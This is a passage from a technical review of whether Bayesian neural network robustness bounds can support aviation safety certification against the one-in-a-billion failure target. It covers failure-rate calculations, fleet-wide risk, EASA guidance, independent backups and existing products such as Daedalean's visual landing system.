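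|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Yes |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | No |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | No |

The lowest rate comes from a rough calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the total equally:

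$$\frac{10^{-6}\times0.1}{100}=10^{-9}$$

The published BNN certificates use very different numbers, which cannot be compared directly with the one-in-a-billion figure. In the collision-avoidance experiment, a region of inputs counted as safe if the lower bound on probabilistic robustness was above 0.98, so networks that are unsafe in that region could make up as much as 0.02 of the posterior. That share does not account for how often aircraft enter the region or what happens after a wrong advisory. The one-in-a-billion figure is a rate of catastrophic failures over time, whatever their cause.

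Suppose an airline draws one network from the posterior and installs it in every aircraft. A bound of 0.98 then means there is at most a 2% chance of having drawn a network that gives an unsafe output somewhere in that region, not that the system works in 98% of encounters. If the airline did draw such a network, every aircraft in the fleet has the same fault.

To get from such bounds to a failure rate, an engineer needs at least this calculation:

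$$\text{catastrophic failures per hour}\ \le\ \sum_i e_i\,u_i\,c_i+r$$

Here $e_i$ is how often an aircraft enters region $i$ per flight hour, and $u_i$ is the largest possible share of unsafe networks, such as 0.02. The factor $c_i$ is the probability that an unsafe output in that region leads to a catastrophe despite the pilot and other safeguards. The last term, $r$, covers everything outside the proof, including broken sensors and situations that no region includes. The $e_i$ and $c_i$ must come from flight data and simulations.

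Suppose an aircraft enters such a region once in 10,000 flight hours, every region has a bound of 0.98, and one unsafe output in 100 leads to a catastrophe. Ignoring $r$, the highest possible rate is

$$10^{-4}\times0.02\times0.01=2\times10^{-8}$$

This is 20 times the permitted rate. If each encounter passes through 20 regions, it is 400 times the permitted rate. With one region per encounter, the bound would have to rise to 0.999 to meet the target, which would leave no allowance for $r$.

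If the whole fleet uses one network, the rate of $2\times10^{-8}$ is an average over the networks that might have been installed. With a probability of at least 98%, the installed network is safe in a given region and adds nothing to the rate. If it is unsafe and fails throughout the regions that aircraft enter, the rate could be $10^{-6}$, a thousand times the target. An authority might reasonably reject this risk even if the average met the target. The airline could avoid the problem by verifying the one network it installs.

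Some of these bounds are too pessimistic because a network counts as unsafe if it fails at a single point in a region, even if no aircraft ever reaches that point. Kwiatkowska and Zhang mention quantitative verification, which computes the share of inputs that satisfy a property. That share is closer to a failure rate, although the engineer would still have to weight the inputs by how often they occur.

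Ordinary testing cannot replace this calculation. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per flight hour, an aircraft type would have to fly three billion hours without a failure. That would take a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a thousand years.

Conventional software does not pass such a test either. EASA explains that traditional safety assessments attribute random failures only to hardware and do not quantify software reliability. They rely on a strict development process to keep software errors rare enough. For machine learning, the agency wants cautious estimates of failure probabilities, based on performance measurements, where the safety assessment needs numbers. It acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further research.

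An independent backup would lower the reliability required of the network. If the network gives a dangerous output once in 100,000 flight hours, and the backup misses one dangerous output in 10,000, both fail once in a billion hours. This figure assumes that their failures are independent. If one in 1,000 of the network's dangerous outputs has a cause that also defeats the backup, the combined rate is about 11 times as high. EASA therefore asks applicants to check that the errors of supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated. Networks drawn from one posterior would make poor backups for one another, because they share their training data and usually their inputs.

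### Products

We found no approved or trialled product in any of these sectors that uses a distribution over weights. The closest example is Daedalean's visual landing system, which EASA uses as a case study. According to AIN (2024), the system uses a forward-looking camera to track the runway in daylight and good visibility, and tells the pilot how far the aircraft is from the planned glide path. It also outputs an uncertainty and flags that show whether its guidance is valid. A single network can output an uncertainty, so this does not imply a BNN. EASA and Daedalean's earlier joint report on neural networks in aviation, *CoDANN II*, has a section on estimating and validating uncertainty.

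In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named two other systems as likely early approvals, one that warns of runway overruns and one that detects other aircraft. Companies rarely publish how such products compute their uncertainty, so a Bayesian neural network could be in use without any public record.
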